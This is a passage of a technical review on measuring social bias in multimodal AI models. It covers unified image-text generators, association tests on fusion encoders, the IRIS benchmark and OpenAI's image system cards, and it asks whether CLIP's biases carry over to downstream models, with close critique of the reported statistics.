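|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 5.4 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 36.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 | 62.6 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 56.1 |

The gap depends heavily on the type of question. UniWorld-V1 has almost no gap on world knowledge and a very large one on reasoning. The gap is reversed for BAGEL on questions about editing a picture, where it got 75.7% right with images and 59.2% with text.

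BAGEL answered 52.2% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in both forms. If success in the two forms were independent, the figure would be 0.882 × 0.585, or 51.6%. Some questions are harder in both forms, which should push the figure well above that. Knowing an answer in text therefore seems to have helped BAGEL very little in generating it. GPT-Image-1 did better on reasoning, with 51.0% right in both forms against the 40.9% expected if the two were independent.

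The benchmark also combines the results into a gap score from 0 to 100, but the score is hard to interpret. On questions about numbers, the model OneCAT got 9.0% right in text and 9.8% in images, yet its gap score is 62 because it was usually right on different questions in each form. The percentages are more useful, especially when reported with the share of questions it got right in both forms.

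Poor drawing ability doesn't explain every failure. Jiang and colleagues asked models 2,164 questions and had them answer each one in text and again in a picture of the written answer. In a control test, the models received the correct answer and only had to display it. They did well in text and in the control test but failed badly when they had to both work out the answer and display it. Models that were good at displaying given text were hardly any better at doing both.

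BAGEL generates pictures much more accurately when it first writes down its reasoning. In the tests with arithmetic and made-up rules by Niu and colleagues, it averaged 3% when it generated the picture directly and 51% when it first reasoned in text. Its language model already had the ability, but ordinary image generation made little use of it. Janus-Pro and BLIP3-o, tested only without written reasoning, both averaged under 2%. The researchers then trained BAGEL on pictures it had generated correctly with written reasoning, but left the reasoning out of the training data. Its accuracy without reasoning on the easiest arithmetic prompts rose from 7% to 29%.

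Li, Hong and colleagues studied the opposite direction, from pictures to text. They invented 350 facts, such as the number 10 on the jersey of a fictional person called Arvenbrock, and trained models to generate pictures that showed these facts. The training prompts named Arvenbrock but not the number. They then asked the models for each fact in text, without a picture.

| Model | Correct in generated images | Correct in text answers |
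|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |
| Random guessing | – | 16.0% |

Only SenseNova-U1 did better than guessing in text, and only slightly. It put the right number on 88% of the jerseys and similar objects but never gave the right number in words. Training on examples that combined a picture, an observation about it and a written answer improved the text answers even for facts outside those examples, so the design doesn't make the gap between images and text permanent.

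The models learned these invented facts during brief extra training, and associations learned over a whole training run may transfer better. But if social associations behave like the invented facts, a model could learn to depict nurses as women without showing that association in its text answers.

### Is Qwen-Image a unified model?

Qwen-Image, Alibaba's image generator, is a borderline case that researchers classify differently. Niu and colleagues class it as unified. Jiang and colleagues do too, and group it with BLIP3-o. Wang, Chen and colleagues list it as a generation-only model, next to FLUX.1-dev.

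Layout alone can't show whether a model is a hybrid. Qwen-Image and BLIP3-o both pass a language model's output to a diffusion network. FLUX.2 dev does the same with a vision-language model's output, and Black Forest Labs presents it as an image generator. If Qwen-Image counts as unified because its prompt encoder can interpret photographs, FLUX.2 dev should too. The rule in *Janus* is too strict, since it would exclude BLIP3-o, which its developers trained and released for both interpreting and generating images.

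The pictures don't settle it either. These are the percentages of correct image answers on GapEval:

| Model | Class in GapEval | World knowledge | Numbers | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | Unified | 58.5 | 8.4 | 75.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen-Image | Generation only | 57.8 | 1.0 | 76.6 | 4.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Generation only | 57.1 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 4.9 |

Apart from the questions about numbers, the three models are almost level. Being unified gave BAGEL little advantage in the pictures it generated.

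It is more useful to classify a system by what its released version offers users. BLIP3-o answers questions about photographs and generates pictures, so it is unified. Qwen-Image is a text-to-image model because its developers offer it for making and editing pictures, even though the language model inside it could answer questions by itself. If someone built a chatbot that used that language model for answers and Qwen-Image's diffusion network for pictures, the chatbot would be a unified system with the same weights. A bias study should therefore name the system it tested and the outputs it collected, rather than rely on the model's name to identify its family.

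## Which bias measurements still work on hybrid models?

Researchers can count the people in a hybrid model's pictures and score its written answers as they would for a specialised model. Association tests are harder to apply. A fusion encoder such as ViLT produces one representation of an image and a text together, so it has no separate image embedding to compare with a word embedding. A unified model produces both images and text, and a test of one can miss a bias in the other.

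### Match probabilities in place of cosines

Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, adapted the association test to run on fusion encoders as well as CLIP. Their dataset, MMBias, has 3,500 photographs from Flickr, 250 for each of 14 groups defined by religion, nationality, disability or sexual orientation. They compared the photographs with 60 negative words, such as "terrorist", and 60 positive ones, such as "admirable".

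For CLIP, a photograph's score is its mean cosine with the negative words minus its mean cosine with the positive ones. ALBEF and ViLT were both trained to judge whether an image and a text belong together, so for these models the researchers replaced each cosine with the match probability σ:

φ(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of σ(w, a) − mean over b in B of σ(w, b)

Here w is a photograph, A is the set of negative words and B is the set of positive words. A photograph that matches the negative words with an average probability of 0.30 and the positive words with 0.10 scores 0.20. In the table, a positive number means the model associates the first group more with negative words.

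| Groups compared | CLIP, effect size | ALBEF, probability difference | ViLT, probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim and Christian | 1.72 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Jewish and Christian | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Arab and American | 1.28 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Mental disability and no disability | 1.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Physical disability and no disability | 1.25 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| LGBTQ and heterosexual | 1.67 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

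Janghorbani and de Melo warn against comparing CLIP's scores with those of ALBEF and ViLT. CLIP's scores are differences divided by a standard deviation, while the scores for ALBEF and ViLT are plain differences in probability, based on only the 15 strongest matches. A score of 1.72 for CLIP and 0.37 for ALBEF therefore doesn't mean that CLIP is more biased.

Comparisons within a column are safer. All three models favour Christians over Muslims and Jews, but only CLIP shows a clear effect for physical disability. The small values for ALBEF and ViLT could mean that they have little bias about physical disability, or that their match probabilities are too low to show a difference. If a word has a match probability of 0.003 with one group and 0.001 with another, the difference is only 0.002, but comparing log odds would reveal that the first probability is three times the second.

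The photographs of different groups also aren't counterfactual pairs, so they differ in more than group membership. The word closest to one set of disability photographs in CLIP was "paralyzed", which may just describe what some of them show.

ALBEF gives a similarity before fusion and a match probability after it, so a researcher could run both tests on the same photographs to see whether the order of the groups changes. The study didn't make this comparison. Only the matching test works on ViLT.

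### Word embeddings that change with the picture

In a fusion encoder, the embedding of "lawyer" depends on the picture that accompanies the word. *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) used this to test whether a picture can weaken a stereotype in two early fusion encoders, VisualBERT and ViLBERT.

A text-only model has one embedding for each of the words "man", "woman", "lawyer" and "teacher". A fusion encoder produces twelve embeddings for the same words if each gender word is paired in turn with pictures of a man and a woman, and each job word with pictures of a male lawyer, a female lawyer, a male teacher and a female teacher. The study calls these grounded embeddings, and they allow several versions of the association test.

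Let X be the words for men and Y the words for women. A and B are the two jobs, and a small x or y marks embeddings made with pictures of men or women in that job. With s as the usual association score, the study computes three quantities:

1. With all pictures, Σ s(x, Aₓ ∪ A_y, Bₓ ∪ B_y) − Σ s(y, Aₓ ∪ A_y, Bₓ ∪ B_y). This is the ordinary test, with the jobs shown equally often with men and women.
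2. With matching pictures, Σ s(x, Aₓ, Bₓ) − Σ s(y, A_y, B_y). The word "woman" is now compared only with pictures of female lawyers and female teachers, which contradict any stereotype that women don't do one of these jobs.
3. With switched pictures, ½( |Σ s(x, Aₓ, Bₓ) − Σ s(x, A_y, B_y)| + |Σ s(y, A_y, B_y) − Σ s(y, Aₓ, Bₓ)| ). This is how much the association changes when the people in the pictures change gender.

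The same formulas work for race, with names typical of European Americans and African Americans. These are some of the effect sizes for single-word embeddings:

| Association | Model and source of pictures | All pictures | Matching pictures | Switched pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | VisualBERT, Google Images | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Gender and occupation | ViLBERT, Google Images | 1.80 | 1.77 | −0.25 |
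| Gender and occupation | ViLBERT, Conceptual Captions | 1.44 | 1.94 | 1.89 |
| Race and pleasantness | VisualBERT, Google Images | 0.23 | 1.55 | 1.46 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that the biases come mostly from language and that pictures do little to counter them. The top two rows fit this conclusion. A picture of a female lawyer barely weakened the association between gender and occupation, and switching the pictures had little effect. But in the bottom two rows the pictures mattered a great deal, and matching pictures strengthened the association.

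The published numbers for switched pictures also need some caution. The formula adds absolute values, so it can't give a negative result, yet several of the effect sizes are negative.

The result can also depend on which embedding a researcher uses. For VisualBERT, the association of men with careers and women with family was 0.86 for single words, 1.05 for whole sentences and −0.08 for words taken from within a sentence. The study gives no reason to prefer one, so anyone repeating the test should report all three.

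COCO and Conceptual Captions, which supplied training data for the two models, had enough variety for only two of the tests, both about gender, so most of the study's 10,228 images came from Google.

### Removing gender from the image or the text

Causal mediation analysis tests whether changing part of a model's processing changes its bias. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GLIP, a model that finds objects in photographs. GLIP encodes an image and a list of object names separately, then combines them in a deep-fusion module.

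GLIP sometimes reports an object that isn't in the picture. The bias measure compares how often it makes this mistake in pictures of men and of women:

bias = Σ over objects |false positive rate with men − false positive rate with women|

On COCO, the gaps for 66 kinds of object totaled 1.434, an average of about 2.2 percentage points each. Comparing two random halves of the pictures of men gave a total of 0.278, and doing the same with the pictures of women gave 0.359, so chance accounts for only part of the 1.434. On PASCAL-Sentence, a smaller dataset, GLIP tended to report vehicles in pictures of men and indoor objects, such as furniture, in pictures of women.

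The researchers then removed gender from one input at a time. They either masked the people in the images or replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text.

| Change to the input | Fall in bias, COCO | Fall in bias, PASCAL-Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mask people in the image | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Replace gender words in the text | 15.5% | 5.6% |

The image contributed over twice as much as the text on both datasets. Weng and colleagues split the effect into two components to find out which parts of the model carry it. They measured the indirect effect by leaving the input unchanged and setting some of the model's attention heads to the state they would have had with the masked image. They measured the direct effect by masking the image and keeping those heads in their original state.

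Changing the image encoder alone produced about 53% of the effect of masking the input. In the fusion module, the indirect effect was an 18.1% fall in bias for masked images and a 13.2% fall for replaced words on COCO. Changing both modalities at once reduced bias more than changing either alone, but less than the sum of the two reductions, so their contributions overlap and don't cancel out.

Masking a whole person removes clothes, pose and anything else within the outline, so it overstates the effect of gender itself. In a more specific experiment later in the same study, the researchers swapped each face for one of the opposite gender and averaged the image features from before and after the swap. This reduced bias on COCO by 22.0%, while averaging the text features for "man" and "woman" reduced it by 7.8%. The image still mattered more, but the researchers acknowledge that GLIP's text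 input was only a list of object names, which left little room for the text to contribute.

Ross and colleagues measured associations between words, while Weng and colleagues measured GLIP's mistakes about what a photograph contains. Their results are compatible because, as one would expect, language matters more in the first case and the image in the second. Researchers who attribute a model's bias to one modality need to specify which output they mean.

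This kind of analysis requires access to the model's internals. An auditor can still mask people or replace words in the input of a closed model, because this requires only the final outputs.

### Where biased pictures come from in a unified model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, had six unified models generate 160 pictures for each of 50 occupations. A demographic classifier labelled the people. The bias score is the average difference in frequency over all pairs of groups:

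bias = [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ over pairs i < j of |frequency of i − frequency of j|

where K is the number of groups. If every picture shows the same group, the score is 2/K. The maximum is therefore 1 for two genders, 0.5 for the study's four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations of gender and race.

| Model | Gender (maximum 1) | Race (maximum 0.5) | Combined (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
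| Stable Diffusion | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Emu3 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| VILA-U | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

A gender score of 0.90 corresponds to a split of 95 to 5, and 0.67 to about 83 to 17. The racial scores look smaller but are closer to their maximum. Stable Diffusion's 0.42, which the study calls moderate, is 84% of the maximum. Another of the study's race scores is 0.51, slightly above the formula's maximum, so the actual calculation may have differed a little.

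The researchers then looked for the source of the bias in VILA-U, which generates a picture by predicting image tokens and decoding them. They considered the image tokenizer and the language model.

In a test of the tokenizer, a simple classifier predicted gender with high accuracy from the embeddings of a balanced set of FairFace photographs, so the tokenizer preserves the difference between men and women. When a prompt named a group, as in "Asian professor", the decoded pictures overwhelmingly showed that group.

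Researchers tested the language model by comparing the image tokens it generated for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a firefighter", with those it generated for versions that named a group. The neutral tokens were closest to those for the group that dominated the finished pictures, so the skew was present before the decoder produced an image.

This is good evidence that VILA-U's decoder isn't the main cause of the bias. The language model could have learned the bias from text or from the captioned pictures it was trained on to predict image tokens.

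Liu and colleagues also tested the models' text answers by supplying a blank image and asking for the gender of a person in each occupation, with "male", "female" and "unknown" as options. Most models tended to name one gender. Janus often declined to answer, but its generated pictures had a gender score of 0.87. An auditor who used only the questions would have greatly underestimated the bias in Janus's pictures.

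Fine-tuning gave clearer evidence that the two outputs need separate tests. The researchers trained VILA-U on a balanced set of synthetic pictures in two ways. Training it to interpret the pictures lowered the gender bias score of its generated pictures only from 0.89 to 0.83, while training it instead to generate them from prompts lowered the score to 0.27. The second method also raised the race bias score from 0.48 to 0.51.

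### IRIS tests both tasks

In *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced IRIS, a benchmark that measures bias in both image generation and image interpretation for the same model. They tested seven unified models, two models that only interpret images and three that only generate them. To test generation, they had the models draw about 83,000 pictures of people in 52 occupations. To test interpretation, they asked the models questions about some 27,000 photographs, also covering 52 occupations, and about pairs of images that differ in a demographic attribute.

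IRIS covers gender, age and skin tone, separately and in combination, and has three dimensions:

| Dimension | When generating images | When interpreting images |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal fairness | Do all groups appear equally often with neutral prompts? | Are accuracy and the choice of labels the same for all groups? |
| Real-world fidelity | Do the groups' shares match US and EU statistics? | Does the model's knowledge match the statistics, and do its mistakes drift towards typical jobs for a group? |
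| Steerability | Do success, quality or fit to the prompt suffer when the prompt goes against a stereotype? | Do answers change when only the person's group changes? |

The benchmark combines 60 separate measures. It rescales each so that zero is ideal, treats the results for a dimension as coordinates, and calculates their distance M from the ideal point. The score is

score = S × exp(−K × M)

where S and K are constants for that dimension. A perfect model would score S, which can be more than 100, and a score twice as high doesn't mean half as much bias. In the table, higher is better.

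| Model | Interpreting: ideal | Interpreting: real-world | Interpreting: steerability | Generating: ideal | Generating: real-world | Generating: steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 71 | 70 | 51 | 83 | 69 | 61 |
| BLIP3-o | 62 | 75 | 61 | 35 | 35 | 79 |
| Harmon | 74 | 57 | 36 | 50 | 61 | 50 |
| Janus-Pro | 33 | 57 | 105 | 57 | 42 | 69 |
| Show-o | 68 | 59 | 85 | 70 | 68 | 55 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 52 | 71 | 52 | 65 | 62 | 46 |
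| VILA-U | 40 | 61 | 65 | 60 | 41 | 65 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50 | 64 | 17 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65 | 73 | 48 | – | – | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | – | – | – | 94 | 72 | 53 |
| LlamaGen | – | – | – | 238 | 84 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | – | – | – | 273 | 80 | 50 |

The unified models interpreted images about as fairly as the specialised ones, but in generation, all three specialised generators beat every unified model on ideal fairness and real-world fidelity. Zhao and colleagues call this the "generation gap". On steerability, however, five of the seven unified models beat all three specialised generators.

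Some of the gap may come from labelling errors. IRIS uses its own demographic classifier, ARES, which was 88% accurate on a difficult set of generated pictures. Classification errors tend to make an uneven set of people look more even, so a generator that draws unclear faces could score too high on ideal fairness. It would be worth checking a sample of LlamaGen's pictures by hand, because LlamaGen scored far higher on ideal fairness than FLUX.1-dev despite being the smallest of the three specialised generators, with 847 million parameters.

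The steerability score for generation is also hard to interpret because its components barely correlate. Their internal consistency is 0.20, and the usual minimum is 0.70. A model that follows unusual prompts reliably but draws them badly could get the same score as a model that does the reverse, so the separate components are more informative.

### One model, two profiles

BLIP3-o had the best real-world fidelity of the unified models when it interpreted images and the worst when it generated them. Harmon ranked best on ideal fairness in interpretation and second worst in generation. IRIS summarises each model's results on each task as a three-letter profile, with one letter per dimension. Each of the seven unified models got a different profile for interpretation than for generation.

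Seven mismatches are unsurprising, because random assignment among the eight possible profiles would produce them about 39% of the time. Comparing single letters is more useful, and these agree in 11 of 21 cases, about what coin flips would give. Rank correlations calculated from the published scores are also weak: 0.14 for ideal fairness, −0.11 for real-world fidelity and 0.50 for steerability. With seven models, none of these is statistically distinguishable from zero.

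Part of the mismatch comes from the benchmark, because the same dimension measures different things in the two tasks. On the ideal fairness dimension, for example, a model can recognise everyone's occupation equally well and still draw only men. The scores therefore don't show that a model treats the same stereotype differently in text and pictures. A closer comparison would test one association, such as that between nurses and women, in both text and pictures.

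Zhao and colleagues also checked whether IRIS favours one architecture. They found no significant difference in overall scores between models that combine autoregression with diffusion and purely autoregressive ones (p = 0.76). But the test included five models of the first kind and only two of the second, Janus-Pro and Harmon. The published scores give a difference of 4 points between the group averages, with a 95% confidence interval from about −30 to 38. That interval is wide given that the seven overall scores range only from 40 to 96, so the test could have missed a large difference.

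The grouping is also debatable, because Zhao and colleagues put VILA-U among the models that use diffusion, whereas Liu and colleagues describe it as predicting text and image tokens with a single autoregressive loss. The p-value is weak evidence that the benchmark is neutral, and even weaker evidence that architecture has no effect on bias.

### Probes of BLIP3-o and Harmon

The researchers used the benchmark to decide where to look inside two models that interpreted images fairly well but generated unbalanced pictures. In BLIP3-o, they suspected the connection between the language model and the diffusion decoder, because diffusion models had done well in the control tests.

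They found little bias in the parts that interpret images, with scores below 0.06. The language model's embeddings for the pictures to be generated were almost identical, with a consistency of about 0.97. They measured a distortion of about 1.4 in the projection layer, which passes these embeddings to the diffusion decoder, and concluded that this layer amplifies the bias.

In Harmon, by contrast, the projection layer seemed to reduce bias, but the image decoder, which builds the picture over many steps, amplified it within the first 10. Small early imbalances affected the later steps.

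These probes measure bias at successive points in a model, so they indicate where the bias grows. A more direct test would be to correct the bias in the output of BLIP3-o's projection layer, then count the people from each group in the resulting pictures. If the imbalance remained, the layer couldn't be the main cause.

The probes and the work on VILA-U suggest that unified models have no common source of bias. Bias appeared in the language model's image tokens in VILA-U, the projection layer in BLIP3-o and the decoder in Harmon. Developers have to examine each unified model they want to correct, because a fix for another one may change the wrong part.

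### What OpenAI reports about its image generators

Outsiders can't run such probes on closed systems, so they depend on the finished outputs and whatever the developer publishes. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT, unlike the diffusion-based DALL·E, and compares the two on several demographic measures.

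The prompts, such as "a doctor", described people without giving their gender or race. OpenAI generated 20 pictures per prompt. The table covers prompts about a single person. Entropy is scaled from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares of each group).

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
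| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, but the overall share of men doesn't show how uneven the gender split was within individual prompts. A single set of pictures with 79% men would have an entropy of 0.74, but the reported figure is 0.27, about the same as for a split of 95 to 5. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. Women and men mostly appeared in response to different prompts.

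The share of prompts whose pictures show more than one group is easy to understand but very sensitive to labelling errors. If the automatic labels are wrong 2% of the time, a set of 20 pictures that all show men has a 33% chance of appearing to include a woman. OpenAI gives no error rate for the labels in its bias results. The measure also rises with the number of pictures per prompt, so only tests that use the same number can be compared.

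The improvement can't be credited to the autoregressive design, because ChatGPT called DALL·E 3 as a separate tool and the two products probably differed in other ways.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 8, 2026) do not explain how the models generate images or report how often they depict each group. Both focus on testing with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In that test, the main 2.5 model showed users an image that broke the rules for 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0.

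Those figures barely measure stereotypes in ordinary pictures. A generator that drew every doctor as a white man would pass, because no single picture would break a content rule. The test's category for hateful images covers a different kind of harm.

An outsider can still measure bias in ChatGPT Images 2.5 by generating many pictures for each neutral prompt and counting the people from each demographic group. The March 2025 card gives only examples of its prompts, so an outside audit couldn't reproduce its figures exactly or extend them to newer versions. To compare the two versions, an auditor would need to run both on a new set of prompts, which is possible only if the older one is still available.

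In its thinking mode, ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web and make several pictures from one prompt. If the system plans those pictures together, it may vary the people across them, so four pictures from one request are not equivalent to four separate requests. An audit should make each request in a new conversation, record the mode, and calculate its margin of error from the number of requests, not the number of pictures.

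## Can a bias result from one family be applied to another?

CLIP is part of many other models, so an audit of CLIP would save a lot of testing if its results carried over. They carry over well to image search with CLIP's own embeddings. The evidence that they carry over is much weaker for models that write text, and mixed for image generators. Scores from different families are hard to compare directly, even when the tests have similar names.

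### Search results from the same embeddings

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* checked whether association scores predict what a model retrieves. One of its tests used 1,000 portraits from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women) and had three steps.

1. Compute how much closer each portrait lies to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones.
2. Retrieve the 500 texts closest to the portrait from about 20,000, each built around a single word, and average people's ratings of how positive those words are.
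3. Compute the rank correlation between the two numbers over the portraits of one group.

Other versions started from text or measured how often each group appeared in the results. Across two CLIP models and BLIP-2, the 114 correlations averaged 0.83. The average was 0.82 without the 42 that were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words.

A high correlation between association test scores and search results is unsurprising because both come from the same cosine similarities. The differences between groups are more informative. When phrases naming a group retrieved emotionally charged pictures in BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for white women but only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. An association test therefore predicts search results less well for some groups than for others.

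The researchers also report that bias propagates more strongly in larger models. For portraits of white women, the correlation was 0.78 in a CLIP model with about 150 million parameters and 0.88 in one with 430 million. This is weak evidence for a trend because it comes mainly from two models. A higher correlation also means only that the association score predicts the search results better, not that there is more bias.

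### From CLIP to captions and answers

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether CLIP's bias carries over to image-to-text models built on it. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias and attached each to the same language model, Phi-3. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained the connector on the same data each time, so only the encoder differed.

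Before attaching the encoders, they measured MaxSkew and the gap between groups in how often CLIP retrieved the right caption. Afterwards they measured LIC, gaps between groups in answer accuracy and caption quality, and how much the model's answers exaggerated the links between groups and answers in the data. None of the 28 correlations between the earlier and later measures was statistically significant. The strongest, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias afterwards, was 0.61 (p = 0.06). A CLIP model that did better on lighter-skinned people didn't reliably lead to a question-answering model with the same bias.

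With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. By a rough calculation, a single test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time, but would detect one of 0.83 nearly 90% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that transfer is not as strong as it is in retrieval, but weak evidence against moderate transfer.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the bias doesn't transfer because training the connector makes the ten models converge. For each model, they listed the similarity of every pair of images, then computed the cosine between the lists of different models. The average cosine rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it. But two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine even if they are unrelated. If the similarities average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.126, unrelated lists have a cosine of 0.94. If they average 0.90 with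 a standard deviation of 0.07, the cosine is 0.994. The rise could mean only that the connector makes all images look more alike to the model. A correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, would be a better test.

There may also be a simpler explanation. A CLIP bias score doesn't reliably carry over from one kind of photograph to another, so it is unlikely to predict bias in another model's captions. The same study sorted photographs into groups that 29 CLIP models agreed on. Gender bias over the whole set had a correlation of 0.59 with gender bias on watermarked photographs, but −0.01 on sports photographs and −0.12 on photographs of guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on photographs of guitars.

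### Changing the picture, the words or both

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, compared encoders with complete image-to-text models on the same questions. They generated pictures of people at work and used an image-editing model to change each person's apparent gender. The model under test then chose between two occupations, such as chief executive and executive secretary. The benchmark has 34,581 pairs of questions covering 177 occupations, and three tests:

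| Test | What changes | How the question refers to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | The person's gender in the picture | "person" |
| Language | The gender word, with the person greyed out | "male" or "female" |
| Combined | Both | "male" or "female" |

For each occupation, the bias is the probability of the correct answer with a man minus the probability with a woman. The bias of a pair is half the difference between the typically male occupation and the typically female one:

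B = ½ [bias(male occupation) − bias(female occupation)]

Suppose a model recognises a chief executive with a probability of 0.80 when the picture shows a man and 0.60 when it shows a woman. For a secretary, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.84. The two biases are 0.20 and −0.14, so B = 0.17. The positive sign means the model follows the stereotype.

Across occupations, the visual and language biases of the image-to-text models had an average correlation of 0.77. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which processes both kinds of input. The vision and language parts could also have learned the same stereotypes separately.

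They then ran the visual test on the image encoders alone. An encoder's bias on an occupation pair was only weakly correlated with the bias of the model built on it (0.26 on average). This table gives bias in percentage points, based on the answers chosen. The CLIP encoder itself scored 9.1, and EVA-G, a similar encoder, scored 8.1.

| Model | Encoder | Correct answers | Bias | Correlation with encoder |
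|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | 52.2% | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | EVA-G | 56.1% | 2.0 | 0.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP | 59.9% | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | CLIP | 64.0% | 3.3 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | CLIP | 68.8% | 4.5 | 0.41 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-G | 77.6% | 5.7 | 0.44 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | CLIP | 78.1% | 9.9 | 0.52 |

The average correlation is weak largely because some models couldn't do the task. LLaVA-1.5-7B was barely better than guessing, and its accuracy changed by 96 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the options, which means it picked nearly the same letter every time. Such a model can't show much bias of any kind. Among the seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher correlation with the encoder (r = 0.94).

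For the three most accurate models, the encoder's bias accounts for about 17% to 27% of the variation between occupation pairs. An encoder audit can therefore help choose which occupations to test, but it can't replace testing the model. EVA-G and InstructBLIP shared only 874 biased question pairs, or 11%.

CLIP's high bias score may also be partly due to how the benchmark was built. The researchers used CLIP to select occupations that it represents similarly, and a change of gender can more easily alter CLIP's choice between two such occupations.

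### Text encoders in image generators

A text-to-image model that uses CLIP's text encoder depends on it for everything it receives about the prompt. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, proved that a sufficiently biased prompt embedding must produce biased pictures. Let e(nurse) be the embedding of "nurse" and e(woman nurse) that of "woman nurse". The total variation distance (TVD) between the pictures for the two prompts then satisfies

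TVD ≤ L √T ‖e(nurse) − e(woman nurse)‖

where T is the length of the denoising process and L limits how quickly the denoising network's output can change as the embedding changes. The proof bounds the difference between the two denoising processes at each moment, adds this up over time and converts the total into a distance between the finished pictures.

If the right-hand side is 0.05, the pictures for "nurse" are almost the same as those for "woman nurse", and hardly any show men. If it is 1 or more, the theorem puts no limit on the difference, because a total variation distance never exceeds 1. The researchers acknowledge that the result applies only when the embeddings are extremely close. The theorem also doesn't show that an unbiased embedding gives balanced pictures.

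They also compared the embeddings of 146 professions with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found a mild correlation between their gender biases. The correlation doesn't show that the pictures inherited the encoder's bias, because the generator also learned from web images in which men and women appear unequally. A CLIP model labelled the people in the pictures as men or women, so errors in CLIP could have affected both measurements of bias.

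*LightFair* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 80 occupations, with 500 pictures each. The bigger the difference between an occupation's text embedding's distance from pictures of men and its distance from pictures of women, the more uneven the generated pictures were. The study then changed the text encoder to even out these distances. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender imbalance score fell from 0.73 to 0.30 and the racial imbalance score from 0.54 to 0.18. In version 2.1, the gender score fell from 0.85 to 0.33 and the racial score from 0.63 to 0.40.

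This is good evidence that changing the text encoder can change who appears in the pictures. It doesn't prove that the bias began in the encoder, because an adjusted encoder could also compensate for a bias in the denoising network, much as adding "female" to a prompt does. The method uses the adjusted encoder only after the first quarter of the denoising process, so the prompt can still influence gender after that point in these versions.

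*LightFair* also concludes that the denoising network amplifies the encoder's bias. This conclusion is less convincing because the paper compares differences between text-text cosine similarities with differences between image-image cosine similarities, which are on a different scale, and does so for only six occupations.

### Inheritance or shared training data?

Two models can have the same bias without either passing it to the other. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives the example that if a dataset pairs many images of women with derogatory text, CLIP would learn to associate women with negative sentiment. A generator trained on the same pairs could learn a similar association even if its text encoder were neutral.

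To separate the two explanations, researchers need to vary the encoder and the training data independently. Kuchlous and colleagues did part of this by training a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. For the prompts, they used word embeddings with a known gender bias, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman", "philosopher" is closer to "man", and "person" is about equally close to both.

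| Prompt embedding | Balanced training pictures | Unbalanced training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("person") | 50.4% women | Not tested |
| Closer to "woman" ("nurse") | 59.6% women | Not tested |
| Closer to "man" ("philosopher") | 44.6% women | Not tested |

The training pictures can't explain these differences, so the result supports inheritance. But after discarding pictures that were unclear or didn't fit the prompt, the reviewers could use only 109 of nurses and 130 of philosophers. The margins of error are about 9 percentage points, and the result for philosophers alone is compatible with an even split. The 15-point difference between nurses and philosophers is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02), though it comes from a single trained model.

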